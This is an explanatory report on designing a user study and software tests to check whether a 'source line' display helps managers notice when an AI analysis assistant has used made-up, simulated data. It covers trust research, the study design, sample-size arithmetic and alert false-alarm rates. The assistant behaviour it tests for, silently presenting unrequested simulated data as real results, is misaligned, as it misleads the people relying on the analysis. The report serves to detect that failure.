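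That is a useful improvement, but most people still accepted the wrong answers. One reason may be that 189 of the 308 never opened a link. The clinic's source line avoids this problem by putting the important information on the screen.

Sources can also reassure people without good reason. In an experiment with 4,927 US adults, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found that references increased trust in AI search results by the same amount whether or not the links were valid. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that even random citations increased trust, although people who checked them trusted the answers less. A tick beside a number could have a similar effect, so a test has to include analyses that readers should reject.

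The test also has to include analyses that participants should accept, because a display can reduce reliance on bad answers by making people suspicious of everything. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer logic questions and estimate the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with good or bad AI advice. The researchers tried a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that left out the final answer. These changes mostly made people rely less on the AI in general. Only the disclaimer made them better at telling good advice from bad, and only on the logic questions.

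Labels can even affect how people judge unlabelled content. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people to judge news posts with images. Labelling the AI-generated images made people less likely to believe the claims posted with them, whether those claims were true or false, and more likely to believe false claims posted with human-made images. A manager who is used to warnings about made-up data might likewise assume that a chart without a warning is correct, even if the code has mixed up two groups of real patients.

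The most encouraging result comes from *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), in which 81 people scored true and fabricated summaries. Without any cue, the fabricated summaries averaged 6.28 and the true ones 5.78, a difference that chance could explain. With a simple indicator of how much evidence supported the text, the true summaries scored 4.15 points higher than the fabricated ones.

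However, the researchers had set the indicator themselves, so it was always right. They tested their real detector separately on 200 AI answers, where it had about a 54 per cent chance of ranking a sound answer above a false one, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. A product team likewise needs to test both whether readers act on a correct label and whether the software gets the label right.

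### A planted test for a data-analysis tool

*Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), a study of people who query databases in plain language, calls for deliberately giving users some queries that run but return the wrong result and measuring how often they notice.

Researchers in other fields have run similar tests. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) randomly assigned students to one of four ways of displaying AI solutions to maths problems. Some of the solutions contained planted errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

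The team should recruit people who use charts to make decisions at work but can't program. Asking them to explain a few lines of Python is a better check than asking whether they can code. The invitation should describe a study of decisions made with an AI assistant, without mentioning errors or made-up data. Virk and Liu's participants knew to look for mistakes, but most users of a chat assistant don't. Because the invitation hides the study's purpose, the team needs ethical approval and has to tell participants afterwards which results were made up.

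Each person plays a clinic manager and gets a short briefing, the clinic's spreadsheets and six AI analyses. Each analysis concerns a proposal, such as paying for text reminders, and the person can approve the proposal, reject it or send the analysis back. Four analyses use the spreadsheets correctly, one uses simulated data, and one uses the right spreadsheet but makes an ordinary mistake, such as swapping two groups.

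The simulated result should contradict the spreadsheet. If the spreadsheet shows that reminders make no difference and the simulated chart shows one third fewer missed visits with reminders, anyone who approves the reminders has probably relied on the simulated chart. The decision that includes simulated data should vary between participants, in case simulated data is easier to spot in some decisions than in others.

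Each person should get only one simulated analysis, because finding it would put them on guard. Even one in six is probably a far higher rate than people meet in practice. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes the prevalence effect, in which people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, so detection is likely to be lower in everyday use than in the test.

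**Displays.** The team randomly assigns each person to one of three versions:

- collapsed code
- the same answer with the code open
- collapsed code with a source line

Each participant should see only one version, because someone who had already seen the source line would notice its absence. If the product also opens a warning above the chart, the test needs a fourth group. The team should prepare all the answers in advance to avoid PaperTrail's delays, and make sure every source line is correct.

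Participants should work alone, with a realistic deadline. In Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study of ChatGPT use, participants opened sources 63.8 per cent of the time, compared with 25.8 per cent in the online experiment. The two studies differed in other ways, but having an observer may well make people more careful. A small bonus for decisions that fit the spreadsheets gives participants a reason to take care without hinting at made-up data. The team should set its exclusion rules beforehand and should not exclude people just for being quick.

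**Measures.** After every decision, the participant explains it in a sentence or two. Most of the results come from the decisions and these explanations.

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Detection | People who question whether the simulated data came from the clinic |
| False alarms | Sound analyses that people send back or call made up |
| Time | Seconds from the chart's appearance to the decision |
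| Decision | People who act on the simulated result |

Two reviewers who don't know which display a person saw should classify the explanations. At the end, the team can ask people directly whether any of the data seemed made up, but a person who says so only then didn't notice in time.

Ratings of trust or usefulness can't replace these measures. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people judged that one provenance display showed the right amount of information 82 per cent of the time. This result helps a designer decide how much to display, but it doesn't measure how many false answers people would catch.

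### How many people to recruit

Suppose 10 per cent of people detect the simulated data with collapsed code, and the team wants to know whether a source line raises this to at least 40 per cent. The usual settings are a 5 per cent two-sided significance level and 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of finding a difference of this size if it exists. The number of people needed in each group is:

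n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75) + 0.84 × √(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² / (0.4 − 0.1)² ≈ 31.5

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The 0.25 is the average of the two detection rates. Rounding up gives 32 people per group, or 96 in total for three displays.

This is a minimum. Fisher's exact test is more conservative with small groups and requires about 38 people in each. If the team also plans to compare the source line with open code, it should use a stricter significance level of 2.5 per cent for each comparison, which raises the number to about 45 per group, or 135 in total.

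Detecting small improvements requires much larger studies. Distinguishing a 30 per cent detection rate from a 40 per cent rate takes about 356 people per group, so a smaller test can show whether a source line works but not which of two similar wordings works better.

The calculation also counts each person once. Giving 16 people two simulated analyses each wouldn't be the same as recruiting 32 people, because a person who catches one is more likely to catch the other.

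### When most warnings are wrong

As with Luo and colleagues' AI auditor, false alarms can outnumber correct warnings in daily use, even if the display works well in the test. Suppose 2 per cent of analyses use simulated data that nobody requested, and the software flags 95 per cent of these but also 5 per cent of the rest. Many people would call a detector with these rates accurate.

Out of 10,000 analyses, 200 use simulated data, and 190 of those 200 get a warning. So do 490 of the 9,800 that don't use simulated data. About 28 per cent of the 680 warnings are therefore correct. Someone who runs 500 analyses a year would see about 34 warnings, and 24 or 25 of them would be false.

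Precision is the share of warnings that are correct. Catching more of the simulated data barely improves precision, because most warnings are false alarms from sound analyses, which are far more common.

| Simulated data caught | Sound analyses with a warning | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 28% |
| 100% | 5% | 29% |
| 95% | 1% | 66% |
| 95% | 0.2% | 91% |

Precision also falls as simulation becomes rarer, so making the product safer can make its warnings less believable. If a better model reduced unrequested simulation from 2 per cent of analyses to 0.5 per cent, the original detector's warnings would be right only about 9 per cent of the time.

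Hospitals have long had this problem with alerts. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of drug interaction alerts. At one medical centre, clinicians got an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92 per cent of which were later judged clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to give far fewer alerts.

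A doctor may have a good reason to override an alert and prescribe the drug anyway, but *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alerts can lead clinicians to override true ones automatically. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, hospital staff wanted fewer, less disruptive alerts that they could customise.

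This is another reason to display the clinic's warning only when the sandbox's record shows that generated values reached the result. When the software can't tell, "Source unknown" in the source line is enough, and readers won't get used to dismissing the more serious warning.

The team can measure the software's mistakes without recruiting anyone. It runs many sound analyses, including bootstraps and other legitimate uses of random numbers, and counts the false warnings. If a test finds no errors in n tries, the true error rate is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. No false warnings in 1,500 sound analyses would put the false-warning rate below about 0.2 per cent, and no missed warnings in 60 varied simulated analyses would put the miss rate below about 5 per cent.

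### Pass and fail criteria

These criteria assume 45 people per group. The thresholds are judgements about what a useful display should achieve, and a reviewer should set them before seeing any results.

| Part of the test | The display passes if |
|---|---|
| Missed simulations | The software misses none of 60 varied cases |
| False warnings | The software gives none in 1,500 sound analyses |
| Detection | At least 36 of the 45 people with the source line detect the simulated data, significantly more than with collapsed code |
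| Decision | No more than 9 of those 45 act on the simulated result |
| Sound analyses | People with the source line send back or call made up no more than 10% |
| Ordinary mistakes | At most 5 fewer people catch the mistake than with collapsed code |
| Time | The source line adds no more than 15 seconds to the median sound analysis |

A display has to pass every part of the test. One that raised detection from 10 to 40 per cent would be a clear improvement but would still fail, because most people would miss a plain statement that the data are made up. Even with 36 detections out of 45, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 66 to 89 per cent. The limit for ordinary mistakes would reveal only a large drop, so a company that relies heavily on these charts should use bigger groups.

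If people notice that the data is simulated but act on it anyway, clearer wording probably won't help. The team could instead make the chart harder to use by mistake, for example by not drawing it until the manager clicks "Show made-up data".

The team should rerun the software tests with every new model, because a new model may generate data in ways the recorder doesn't detect. It needs to repeat the test with readers only when the display changes.
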